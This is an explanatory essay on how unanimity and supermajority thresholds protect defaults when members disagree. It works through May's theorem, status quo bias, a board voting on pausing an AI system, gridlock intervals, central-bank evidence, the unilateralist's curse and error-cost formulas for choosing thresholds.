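# Unanimity and supermajority rules for overriding a default, and their effects when members hold different beliefs

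## Defaults, voting thresholds and vetoes

For some decisions, many voting bodies require more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds, three-quarters or all of their members. Until enough members agree, a default option stands without having to win a vote. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) gives several examples. A simple majority of both houses of the US Congress can declare war, but overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds, and closing a debate in the Senate takes three-fifths. When the paper was written, nearly a third of American states required between three-fifths and three-quarters of the legislature to raise taxes. These rules matter most when members disagree, and their effects depend a good deal on why the members disagree.

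The *default* is whatever stays in force, or takes effect, if the vote for a change fails. An *override* is a decision that replaces the default. The *threshold* is the number of votes, q out of n members, that an override needs. Under a *unanimity rule*, q equals n, so every member must agree. A *supermajority rule* sets q above a simple majority but below n. Writers often call the default the status quo, and it usually is, but Goodin and List point out that any option could be the default. When a law has an expiry date, the default is that it lapses, and those who want to keep it must win a vote to renew it.

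The number of votes needed to override a default also determines how many members can block the change. If a proposal needs q votes from a group of n members, it can still pass when n − q members refuse, but not when one more does. The smallest *blocking group* therefore has n − q + 1 members. On a board of nine with a two-thirds rule, six members can override the default and four can protect it. (The threshold is based on all members, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the default.) As q rises, the smallest blocking group shrinks. Under unanimity, any single member has a *veto*, the power to keep the default whatever the others want.

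It follows that "all must agree to change" and "any one member may keep things as they are" are the same rule. Five members can cast yes and no votes in 32 different patterns. Under either description, only the pattern with five yes votes brings about the change, and the other 31 leave the default in place. The first description suggests consensus, while the second suggests one person blocking four. Both impressions are accurate, because the change needs every member's support and the default needs only one supporter.

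For the same reason, the rule "the board acts only by unanimity" is ambiguous unless the default is specified. If a machine keeps running unless all members agree to stop it, any one member can keep it running, whereas any one member can shut it down if it stops unless all agree to continue.

### What a higher threshold gives up

Simple majority rule makes the natural point of comparison, because it favours neither option. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

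- *Decisiveness*: the rule yields a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- *Anonymity*: only the number of votes on each side matters, not who cast them.
- *Neutrality*: if every member switched sides, the result would switch as well. Goodin and List call this symmetry. They write a vote for the change as 1 and a vote against it as −1, and if f(v) is the result of a list of votes v, the condition is f(−v) = −f(v).
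- *Positive responsiveness*: a member who moves towards an option never damages its chances, and if the result was a tie, that one move breaks it.

The proof is short for five members who all vote. By anonymity, only the vote count matters. Suppose the default won when three members voted for the change and two for the default. By neutrality, the change would then win when two voted for it and three for the default. If one member then switched from the default to the change, the change would go from winning to losing, which responsiveness forbids. Suppose instead that three to two were a tie. By neutrality, two to three would also be a tie. But one member switching sides turns one count into the other, and responsiveness requires a single switch to break a tie. So the change must win with three votes, and therefore also with four or five. By neutrality, the same holds for the default.

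If the threshold is raised to four of five votes, a three-to-two vote in either direction leaves the default in place. The rule is still anonymous, because it doesn't matter which four members vote for the change. But it is no longer neutral, because the change needs four votes to win and the default needs only two. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes a rule without neutrality as containing a ranking of the options before anyone has voted.

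May's theorem shows what a supermajority rule gives up, but not that giving it up is a mistake. Most people think a criminal court should favour acquittal, for example. Goodin and List accept such cases but hold that anyone who defends a supermajority rule must separately justify favouring that particular option and favouring it by that much. Where neither justification is available, they take seriously the political theorist Brian Barry's complaint that nobody could have assembled the required majority for the status quo either.

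Goodin and List also study a rule that protects minorities without favouring either option, by requiring the same large majority for both. If each option needs four votes out of five, a three-to-two division gives no result. They prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat the two options equally, and produce a result whenever one side has more votes than the other, though a rule can do any two of these. A body can sometimes accept having no result. In their example, the state licenses a mild medicine if it is 90% certain that the medicine works, bans it if it is 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it as a folk remedy without official approval. But this works only because there is a third course, which is arguably then the default. A machine that can only be on or off has no third course, so it will be in one of those two states while its supervisors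 fail to agree.

### Bias in the rule and bias in the voter

A threshold gives the default an advantage through the way votes are counted, even if every member weighs the options fairly. Psychologists and economists use a similar term, *status quo bias*, for a person's own tendency to favor the existing option, which affects their choice before any votes are counted.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, demonstrated the bias with questionnaires given to students at Boston University and Harvard. In one version of a problem, students were told they had inherited money from a great-uncle and chose among investments that were all presented as new. In other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and the costs of switching were insignificant. Students were more likely to choose an investment when they already held it. The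 effect was weaker when they had a strong preference and stronger when there were more alternatives. To illustrate its size, Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated from their results to an election that two candidates would split evenly if neither held office. If one were the incumbent, that candidate would win by 59% to 41%. They meant this as a metaphor, not a claim about real elections. The basic finding has held up fairly well. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the original problems in two pre-registered experiments, each with a little over 300 American participants, and found strong support for the bias in every problem except a choice of car colour.

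The two kinds of bias can add up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of five members independently has an even chance of favouring a change. Then suppose a psychological leaning of the size in the election example lowers that chance to 41%.

| Votes needed to override | Smallest blocking group | Chance of an override, even-handed members | Chance of an override, members who lean to the default |
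|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 3% | 1% |

Each column shows how the result changes with the rule, and each row shows how it changes with the leaning. The exact figures deserve little weight, because real members see much of the same evidence and their votes are far from independent. On these assumptions, though, requiring four votes instead of three lowers the change's chance of passing more than the psychological leaning does. A body can remove the bias in its rule by amending the rule, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found no obvious cure for the bias in voters beyond urging them to weigh the options evenly. Most of the students they debriefed accepted the general pattern but doubted that it applied to them.

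### Three sources of disagreement

Members may vote on opposite sides because they have different *aims*, meaning that they want different things. Two town councillors can accept the same forecast of the minutes a new road would save and the trees it would destroy, and still vote differently because one cares more about the trees. More facts would not resolve their disagreement.

Disagreement can also come from *private information*, evidence that one member has and the others lack. For example, an engineer who has seen a failed test might vote against a launch that her colleagues support. In principle, she can end the disagreement by showing them the result, provided they interpret it as she does.

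The remaining possibility is that members have *heterogeneous beliefs*, meaning that they share the same aims and evidence but still reach different probabilities. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, give the example of a general and her advisers who all want to win a war at the least cost but disagree about the enemy's strength, and so about how many troops to send. Hearing one another's opinions does not change their minds. Unlike the councillors, they would agree at once if they learned the enemy's true strength.

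Che and Kartik's model shows why shared evidence narrows such a gap without closing it. Each person starts with a *prior*, a belief held before the evidence arrives, centred on some estimate μ. Everyone then sees the same piece of evidence s. Each person's new estimate is a weighted average,

ρs + (1 − ρ)μ,

where the weight ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger the more precise the evidence is compared with the prior. Say the general starts from 20,000 enemy troops and her adviser from 40,000, a scouting report puts the number at 30,000, and both give the report a weight of three-quarters. The general moves to 27,500 and the adviser to 32,500. A gap of 20,000 has become a gap of 5,000, which may still be enough for them to want different armies. Only perfectly precise evidence, with ρ equal to 1, would remove it.

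Economists have mostly kept this kind of disagreement out of their models by assuming that everyone starts from the same prior. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with a common prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If everyone does share a prior, reasonable people should not openly and persistently disagree about a matter of fact. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists should insist on this assumption. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both tastes and probabilities separately for each person, and economists readily let tastes differ. The usual defence is that enough shared experience will remove differences in belief, a claim that Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz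 (2006) examine in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*. That defence looks weak for events that nobody has yet experienced.

### A board of five

As an example, a five-member board supervises an AI system already in public use and can either leave it running or pause it. The members agree that serious harm from the system would be a loss of 100 units, that a pause would be a loss of 8, and that a pause would prevent the harm. They have read the same test results and incident reports, and none is withholding information. Their estimates of the probability of serious harm if the system keeps running are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

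A member who thinks the probability is p expects a loss of 100p from leaving the system on and a loss of 8 from pausing it. The two are equal when p is 8%, which is the *break-even probability*, above which stopping an activity has the lower expected loss. All five members accept this figure because it depends only on the sizes of the two losses, 100 and 8. They disagree about whether the system's probability is above it. The members who estimate 2% and 5% expect to lose less by letting the system run, and the members who estimate 10%, 20% and 40% expect to lose less by pausing it.

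Recorded estimates of AI risk vary at least as much as the board's twentyfold range, which may look contrived for people with the same documents. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, a gap that arises when a minority gives very high numbers. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard averaged 50.5% beforehand, though they were a self-selected group and answered a slightly different question. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical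 group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to 1. These figures concern the whole future of AI rather than one supervised system, so they support the width of the board's range but not the level of its estimates.

Three members of the board favour a pause and two oppose it. The outcome depends on the voting threshold and on whether the system runs or stops while they disagree.

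## Whose view decides under each threshold

On the five-person board, a pause that needs q votes passes only if at least q members' estimates are above the 8% break-even, which is the case when the qth-highest estimate is above 8%. The member who holds that estimate is the *pivotal member*, whose vote decides whether the board reaches the threshold.

| Votes needed to pause | Pivotal member's estimate | Result |
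|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 40% | System pauses |
| 2 of 5 | 20% | System pauses |
| 3 of 5 | 10% | System pauses |
| 4 of 5 | 5% | System runs |
| 5 of 5 | 2% | System runs |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four changes the outcome even though no member's estimate has changed. Under unanimity, the system runs whenever the lowest estimate is below 8%, whatever the other four are. It would still run if those four members all came to think that serious harm was 90% likely. It would also still run if the 2% member went up to 9%, because the lowest estimate would then be 5%, which is still below 8%.

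If the default is reversed, so that the system stops unless all five vote to continue, the 40% member becomes pivotal instead. A unanimity rule always makes the most extreme member at one end of the range pivotal, and the default determines which end. (The table assumes that members vote on their own estimates, which members who think about the rule may not do.)

A useful comparison for these results is a single probability that combines all five members' estimates. The mean of the estimates is 15.4% and the median is 10%. Another common method is to average the log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. Averaging the logarithms of the five members' odds and converting back to a probability gives about 10.3%. This is lower than the mean because every doubling of the odds counts as an equal step on a log scale, which reduces the influence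 of the 40% estimate.

All three figures exceed 8%, so a board that acted on any of them would pause the system. Under unanimity the system keeps running, and at the mean estimate the board accepts an expected loss of 15.4 units to avoid a loss of 8. The log-odds average is the most sensitive of the three to a confident sceptic. If the lowest estimate fell from 2% to less than about 0.5%, this average would drop below 8%, while the median would not change and the mean would still be about 15%.

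This doesn't show that the true probability is above 8%, and the member who estimates 2% may be right. But her estimate decides the outcome only because it is the lowest, which is not evidence that she is a better judge than her colleagues.

### Larger boards

Adding members makes unanimity harder to reach. When a board grows from five to nine, its lowest estimate can fall but cannot rise. The four new members can therefore block a pause that the original five would have agreed on, but they cannot bring one about if any of the original five opposes it.

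Suppose that each member independently favours a change with probability 0.8. Under unanimity, the change passes 33% of the time with five members (0.8⁵) and 13% of the time with nine (0.8⁹). If four votes out of five are enough, it passes 74% of the time, which combines a 41% chance of exactly four votes in favour with the 33% chance of all five. Requiring seven votes out of nine also gives 74%. But if any two of the nine members can block the change, as they can under the four-of-five rule, it needs eight votes and passes only 44% of the time.

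The effect is smaller on real boards, where votes are less independent. If members always agreed with one another, the change would pass 80% of the time regardless of board size. The effect depends on how many members, or groups of members, decide separately.

*Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo, 2026) simulates a parliament of 1,000 members, with two disciplined parties and some independents drawn by lot. Party members back every proposal from their own side and vote together on the rest. If the larger party has 600 seats and there are no independents, it can pass proposals alone under simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule it needs votes from the smaller party, whose 400 members can together block any proposal. Adding independents makes these blocs smaller, but each independent accepts a typical proposal only about a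 quarter of the time. With more than 332 independents, the two parties together no longer have two-thirds of the votes.

Fewer proposals passed under higher thresholds in these simulations, but efficiency was not always lower. The paper measures efficiency as the share of proposals passed multiplied by their average social benefit. A higher threshold could improve this score when one party was dominant, but only a simple majority reliably kept it high when the parties were close in size.

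### Veto players and gridlock

The board chooses between on and off, but many bodies choose a point on a scale, such as a tax rate or a speed limit. Political scientists study these choices with *spatial models*, in which each member has a preferred point and likes other points less the further they are from it.

A committee has five members, who prefer interest rates of 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4%. The current rate is 2.75%, and changing it takes four votes. Three members want a higher rate and two want a lower one, so the rate stays. Neither side would have four votes at any other current rate from 2.5% to 3.5% either. This range of defaults that cannot be changed is called the *gridlock interval*. In general, if n members are numbered from the lowest preferred point to the highest and a change needs q votes, the interval runs from the preferred point of member n − q + 1 to that of member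 q. Under simple majority with an odd number of members, it is only the median member's preferred point. Under unanimity, it runs from the lowest preferred point to the highest, which here is 2% to 4%.

George Tsebelis built a general theory of political institutions on this idea in his 2002 book *Veto Players*. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement a change requires, such as a president, a second chamber or a party in a coalition. The default can change only if some alternative is at least as good for all of them. Adding a veto player can widen the gridlock interval only if the newcomer's preferred point lies outside the existing range. This qualifies the earlier point about large boards, because adding a ninth member with moderate views to a committee that requires unanimity doesn't make the default harder to change.

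Keith Krehbiel had applied similar reasoning to the US Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), starting from the rules on closing debate and overriding a president's veto. Suppose a single chamber has 100 senators ordered from left to right, and the president is to the right of nearly all of them. Moving a law to the right takes 60 votes to end debate, so the 41st senator from the left must agree. Moving a law to the left takes 67 votes to override the president's veto, so the 67th must agree. Any existing law between those two senators' positions stays where it is, so a party can win a majority in an election and still be unable to change it.

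However, a list of formal vetoes can mislead, because some go unused. The British monarch must assent to every Act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Other bodies seek more agreement than their written rules require. The Bank of Canada Act gives the Governor the power to make decisions, but in practice the members of the Bank's Governing Council decide by consensus.

### Evidence from central banks

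Interest-rate committees are a good place to look for unwritten thresholds, because they make the same kind of decision many times and the previous rate is a clear default. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, used the decisions of the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, Sweden's Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve to compare four models:

- *Simple majority*: the median member's preferred rate wins.
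- *Dictator*: the chair decides alone.
- *Agenda-setting*: the chair controls which proposals go to a vote.
- *Consensus*: a change needs a supermajority.

They estimated each model by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed decisions most probable. The consensus model fitted best at all five banks, although the banks' formal procedures differ.

The models differ in how often they predict a rate change. A rate set by the median member would follow every shift in that member's view of the economy, while under a supermajority rule small shifts leave the rate unchanged. In the example above, suppose bad news about inflation raises every member's preferred rate by half a point. The gridlock interval moves up to between 3% and 4%, so the current rate of 2.75% now lies below it and four members will vote for an increase. The consensus model predicts a move only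 to the nearer end of the interval, 3%, although the median member now wants 3.5%. Central banks do change their rates infrequently, which Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2005) set out to explain in an early draft of *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee*.

The consensus model fits better than three rivals, but that does not establish that these committees follow a supermajority rule. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, themselves called that assumption ad hoc and showed that the same behaviour could arise without it. In their newer model, a change needs a majority of the committee and the chair's consent. The chair proposes first, and if the proposal fails, the median member has some chance of making a counter-proposal. A rate between the chair's preferred rate and the median member's stays in place, because any change would make one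 of them worse off. When the chance of a counter-proposal is neither very low nor very high, the outcomes match those of the consensus model.

They tested this on the Federal Reserve's meetings from October 1974 to December 2008. A model in which the chair makes moderate concessions to the median member fitted better than one in which the chair dictates policy, even though the chair's proposal always passed in those years. This held over the whole period and separately for each of the five chairs. The comparison was fair because the dictator in their model ignored any gap of 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) or less, and so also had a reason, though of a different kind, to leave the rate alone. The evidence for gridlock intervals is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular unwritten threshold.

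Other studies support this. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, examined more than 20 years of decisions in London, Washington and Frankfurt and found that all three central banks seemed to value unanimity, whatever the formal type of their committee. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni found that the Bank of Israel had a stronger tendency to keep the existing rate after a committee replaced its single decision-maker, though a before-and-after comparison at one bank cannot rule out other causes. In *Dissent in monetary policy decisions*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2014) noted that dissents help to forecast later decisions. Using individual votes from the Bank of England and the Riksbank, they found that obstacles to agreement partly explain this, which makes sense if dissenters often want changes that their colleagues will accept only later.

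The members in the 2020 model have different aims. They agree on the ideal inflation rate but differ in how much they mind inflation being above or below it. Different beliefs about how the economy works could separate their preferred rates in much the same way. The central-bank evidence therefore shows that disagreement tends to protect the default, but gives little indication of why members disagree.

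### The unilateralist's curse

Some arrangements let any one member make a change, rather than block it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. The most optimistic country's view decides the outcome, even if all twenty care only about the common good.

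The name comes from the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. In the model, an initiative has a true value V, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. For a harmful initiative, the probability that a lone agent acts is 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of N agents acts is

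1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then F(1) is about 0.84, and a lone agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. In a group of five, everyone holds back with probability 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one agent acts wrongly 58% of the time. No agent is biased towards action, since each is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it.

A veto creates the opposite bias, toward inaction. If V is +1 and all five agents must agree, each supports the initiative with probability 0.84, but the group adopts it only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat acting alone and blocking alone as formally equivalent. They cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, as an example of blocking, although they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests more than different estimates of the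 common good.

The same assumptions give results for the thresholds in between.

| Votes needed to act | Harmful initiative (V = −1) goes ahead | Beneficial initiative (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | over 99% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | over 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | under 1% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | under 1% | 42% |

Only simple majority makes the two errors equally likely here. Whether that is desirable depends on how harmful each error is. The likelihood of error also depends on how widely the estimates spread. If the standard deviation of the estimation errors is 2 instead of 1, a group of five that requires unanimity adopts the beneficial initiative only 16% of the time.

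### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act or block alone, and who care about the common good, should do so less readily, by enough to remove the group's bias. The simplest way to remove it is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides. But these people may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share, as with a method for making a weapon. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that people often still disagree after hearing all the same facts and arguments.

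An agent can instead correct her own estimate. If anyone can act alone, her decision makes a difference only when everyone else has decided against acting, so she should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic of the group. Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which the initiative's true value, V, and the agents' errors all come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One agent alone should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only above 1. By symmetry, if each of four agents can veto an initiative, each should block it only if her estimate is below −1. To make this calculation, an agent must know roughly how many others there are and how error-prone they all are. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it will usually be too demanding for real people.

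It also treats other people's estimates as evidence, which is reasonable when the estimates differ because of independent random errors around the same true value. Members with different beliefs may not see one another's estimates that way.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that members agree to let the group decide, which doesn't require anyone to change her beliefs. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or one procedure would remove the bias, even a rule that the tallest person decides, but a majority vote also protects against individual mistakes because it follows the median estimate. In their five-agent example, majority voting does nearly as well as knowing the true value. If no vote is possible, each agent can choose to act only if she thinks a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something similar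 in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

It is less clear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that counting only those able to act can skew the result, because some people may never have developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. This rule also leaves out everyone else the project would affect.

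A more basic objection is that much recognised progress began with people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit the point about progress, but reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have had so much pressure to conform that the unilateralist's curse offset some of it.

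The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that reply to argue against the principle. It argues that pressure to conform is still strong, through punishment of dissenters, group loyalty and the loss of funding or promotion, so a general rule of deference would mostly slow progress. It recommends arguing about a project's specific harms instead. One commenter suggested a compromise in which people form their opinions independently but take important actions together. The essay's examples are mainly of people who acted alone, so they count against giving others a veto over such actions. They don't show that a board should let one member block the rest.

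In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. Rare disasters leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on each person's model and differ widely, which makes the most extreme estimate more extreme.

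Armstrong adds that where many people can each block a project, they should raise their estimates of its benefit. On the board, where the project is a pause, that advice applies to the 2% and 5% members, who should both block the pause if they go by their own estimates. If they deferred to the majority instead, the board would pause the system. If members always deferred this way, the unanimity rule would produce the same decisions as simple majority.

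## Setting the threshold by the costs of two errors

Under any threshold, a group can err by overriding a default it should have kept (a *wrong change*) or by keeping one it should have overridden (a *missed change*). A higher threshold makes wrong changes rarer and missed changes more common, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Economists first studied one side of this problem, the harm that decisions do to people who vote against them.

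### Being outvoted and reaching agreement

In an 1896 essay on taxation, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that a parliament should need unanimity, or something close to it, to spend public money. He wrote that it would be "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for activities that do nothing for them or even work against them (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* explains that under a unanimity rule everyone would get benefits in line with what they pay in tax.

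A worthwhile project can pass this test if parliament is free to choose how the cost is divided. Suppose a bridge costs 90 and is worth 60, 30 and 10 to three towns. If each town pays 30, the third loses 20 and vetoes the bridge. If they pay 54, 27 and 9, all three gain. A bridge worth less than its cost would fail however the cost was divided, because at least one town would lose. Unanimity therefore separates good projects from bad ones if the towns are honest about what the bridge is worth to them, but each has a reason to understate it. Wicksell settled for three-quarters or seven-eighths of the votes. According to the reference entry *Wicksell, Knut*, he recognised that unanimity would make agreement too hard to reach.

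James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this compromise into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they imagine a person who must choose a voting rule before she knows which issues will come up or which side she will be on. She expects two kinds of cost.

*External costs* are a member's losses from group decisions that go against her. They are highest when any one member can commit the whole group. Suppose anyone in a town can order repairs to their own street, and a property tax on everybody pays for them. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a repair against a small share of its cost, so the town spends too much on roads. External costs fall as more members have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity, where she can veto any decision that would hurt her.

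*Decision-making costs* are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. At low thresholds, they rise slowly as the threshold increases, because the others can turn to someone else if a member asks for too much. Near unanimity, the group needs almost everyone's consent, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock thought these costs might approach infinity in groups of substantial size, if they include the value of bargains the members never strike.

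The best rule has the lowest total. Some invented figures for a group of five show how the two costs combine:

| Votes needed | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 of 5 | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Three votes are best here. If every external cost doubled, the totals for three and four votes would become 26 and 21, and four would be best. For this reason Buchanan and Tullock expected a sensible constitution to contain several voting rules, with stricter ones for decisions that could seriously harm someone. In their example, changing the permitted use of a plot of land may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. They found nothing special about half the votes, and remarked that 51% did not seem much preferable to 49%.

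*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) points out that whether a single intermediate threshold is best depends on the shape of the total-cost curve, which Buchanan and Tullock generally assumed to be a U. If people become easier to persuade as more of their colleagues agree, the last few votes may take little effort to obtain. The best rule can then be unanimity, or no collective decision at all, and several thresholds may be equally good.

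The claim that external costs vanish under unanimity can also mislead, because a veto protects a member only from changes to the default. If the town's existing drains are poisoning a resident's well, she can block a new scheme, but she needs everyone else's consent to get rid of the old one. Buchanan and Tullock count some of this loss among the decision-making costs, as a bargain the members fail to reach. A reader who looks only at the external-cost curve would therefore wrongly conclude that unanimity keeps the resident safe.

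### When simple majority is best

Another approach gives equal weight to a member's disappointment when a change she opposes passes and when a change she supports fails. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) looked for the voting threshold that minimizes a typical member's chance of either outcome. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the only such threshold if nobody knows what the members will want in future and they vote independently.

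In a group of five, simple majority never disappoints more than two members, because the larger side always wins. If a change needs four votes, three members are disappointed when the vote is three to two in favour. If each member is as likely to favour a change as to oppose it, a member is disappointed 31% of the time under simple majority, 38% when four votes are needed and 47% under unanimity.

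This result treats the two disappointments as equally bad. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* makes the same point about Rae's work, noting that *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* finds his result only in symmetric set-ups and that the threshold should otherwise reflect what members stand to gain or lose. Suppose each supporter would gain G from a change and each opponent would lose L. With k supporters among n members, the total gain exceeds the total loss when kG is greater than (n − k)L, or

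k/n > L/(G + L).

If opponents lose four times as much as supporters gain, more than 80% of the members should have to agree. If supporters gain a hundred times as much as opponents lose, support from one member in five is enough.

### A formula for members with the same aims

The members in Rae's model want different things. Members of a jury or safety board may instead all want the correct decision but disagree because their evidence is imperfect. Their votes are then evidence about which decision is correct, and the best threshold follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability.

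Let π be the probability, before anyone votes, that the change is right. Each of n members judges correctly with probability a, which is above one half and is the same whether the change is right or wrong. Their errors are independent. If the change is right, a vote in favour has probability a, and if it is wrong, 1 − a. So each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the change is right by a/(1 − a), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. After k votes in favour and n − k against, the odds are

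[π/(1 − π)] × [a/(1 − a)]²ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

The exponent 2k − n is the margin, the number of votes in favour minus the number against.

Now let R be the cost of a wrong change divided by the cost of a missed one. If the chance that the change is right is P, making the change has an expected cost of (1 − P)R and keeping the default has an expected cost of P, counting a missed change as 1. The change is worth making when P/(1 − P) is at least R. The group should therefore adopt it with k votes when

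[π/(1 − π)] × [a/(1 − a)]²ᵏ⁻ⁿ ≥ R.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush developed this line of work. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) looks for the best rule for people who have the same aims but differ in ability. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best supermajority from the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) gives a result that covers several earlier ones.

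Suppose five members are each right 80% of the time, and the change is initially as likely to be right as wrong. Each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the change is right by 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. A three-to-two vote in favour therefore puts the odds at 4 to 1, a four-to-one vote at 64 to 1, and a unanimous vote at 1,024 to 1. The best threshold rises from three votes to four when wrongly making the change is more than 4 times as bad as wrongly keeping the default, and to five when it is more than 64 times as bad. If it is more than 1,024 times as bad, the default should stay even when all five vote for the change.

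| Votes needed | A right change fails | A wrong change passes | Best when R is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | under 0.1% | 67% | 1/1,024 and 1/64 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | 1/64 and 1/4 |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% | 1/4 and 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% | 4 and 64 |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | under 0.1% | 64 and 1,024 |

Unanimity is the best rule only if a wrong change is at least 64 times as bad as a missed one. If it is more than 1,024 times as bad, even five votes in favour would not justify the change. Simple majority is best over a wide middle range, so a group that thinks one error is two or three times as bad as the other has no reason to use a different rule.

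The lower half of the table matters for protective decisions, where the change is a precaution and missing it could be disastrous. Suppose a wrong change causes a loss of 1 and a missed change causes a loss of 100, so that R is 1/100. One vote out of five should then be enough to make the change. The expected loss per decision is about 0.35 under that rule, 2.9 under simple majority and 34 under unanimity. When the change isn't needed, the one-vote rule still makes it two times out of three, but each of those errors causes a loss of only 1.

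### What moves the best threshold

Because only the margin counts, a five-to-four vote in a group of nine is no better evidence than a three-to-two vote in a group of five, or one member's opinion. The required *share* of votes should therefore fall as the group grows. At R = 100, with the same accuracy and even initial odds, the group needs a margin of at least four votes. If the number of members is odd, the margin must be at least five, which requires five votes out of five, seven out of nine, or 53 out of 101.

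This differs from the rule for members with conflicting aims. If R is 4, or opponents lose four times what supporters gain, a group of 101 should require 81 votes when members disagree about what they want and 51 when they disagree because of random errors. A fixed two-thirds or three-quarters rule in a large assembly is therefore easier to defend as protection for people who would lose from the change than as a safeguard against mistakes. However, this comparison depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is least believable in large assemblies.

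If most proposals are bad, a supermajority can be justified even when the two errors have equal costs. Suppose only one in ten proposals is good, so the initial odds are 1 to 9. A three-to-two vote in favour raises them to 4 to 9, which is still less than even, so four votes are needed. A group also needs a larger majority when its members are less accurate. If each is right only 60% of the time, five votes in favour multiply the odds by about 7.6. With even initial odds, simple majority is then best only when R is between 2/3 and 1.5, and even a unanimous vote doesn't justify a change when R is above 7.6.

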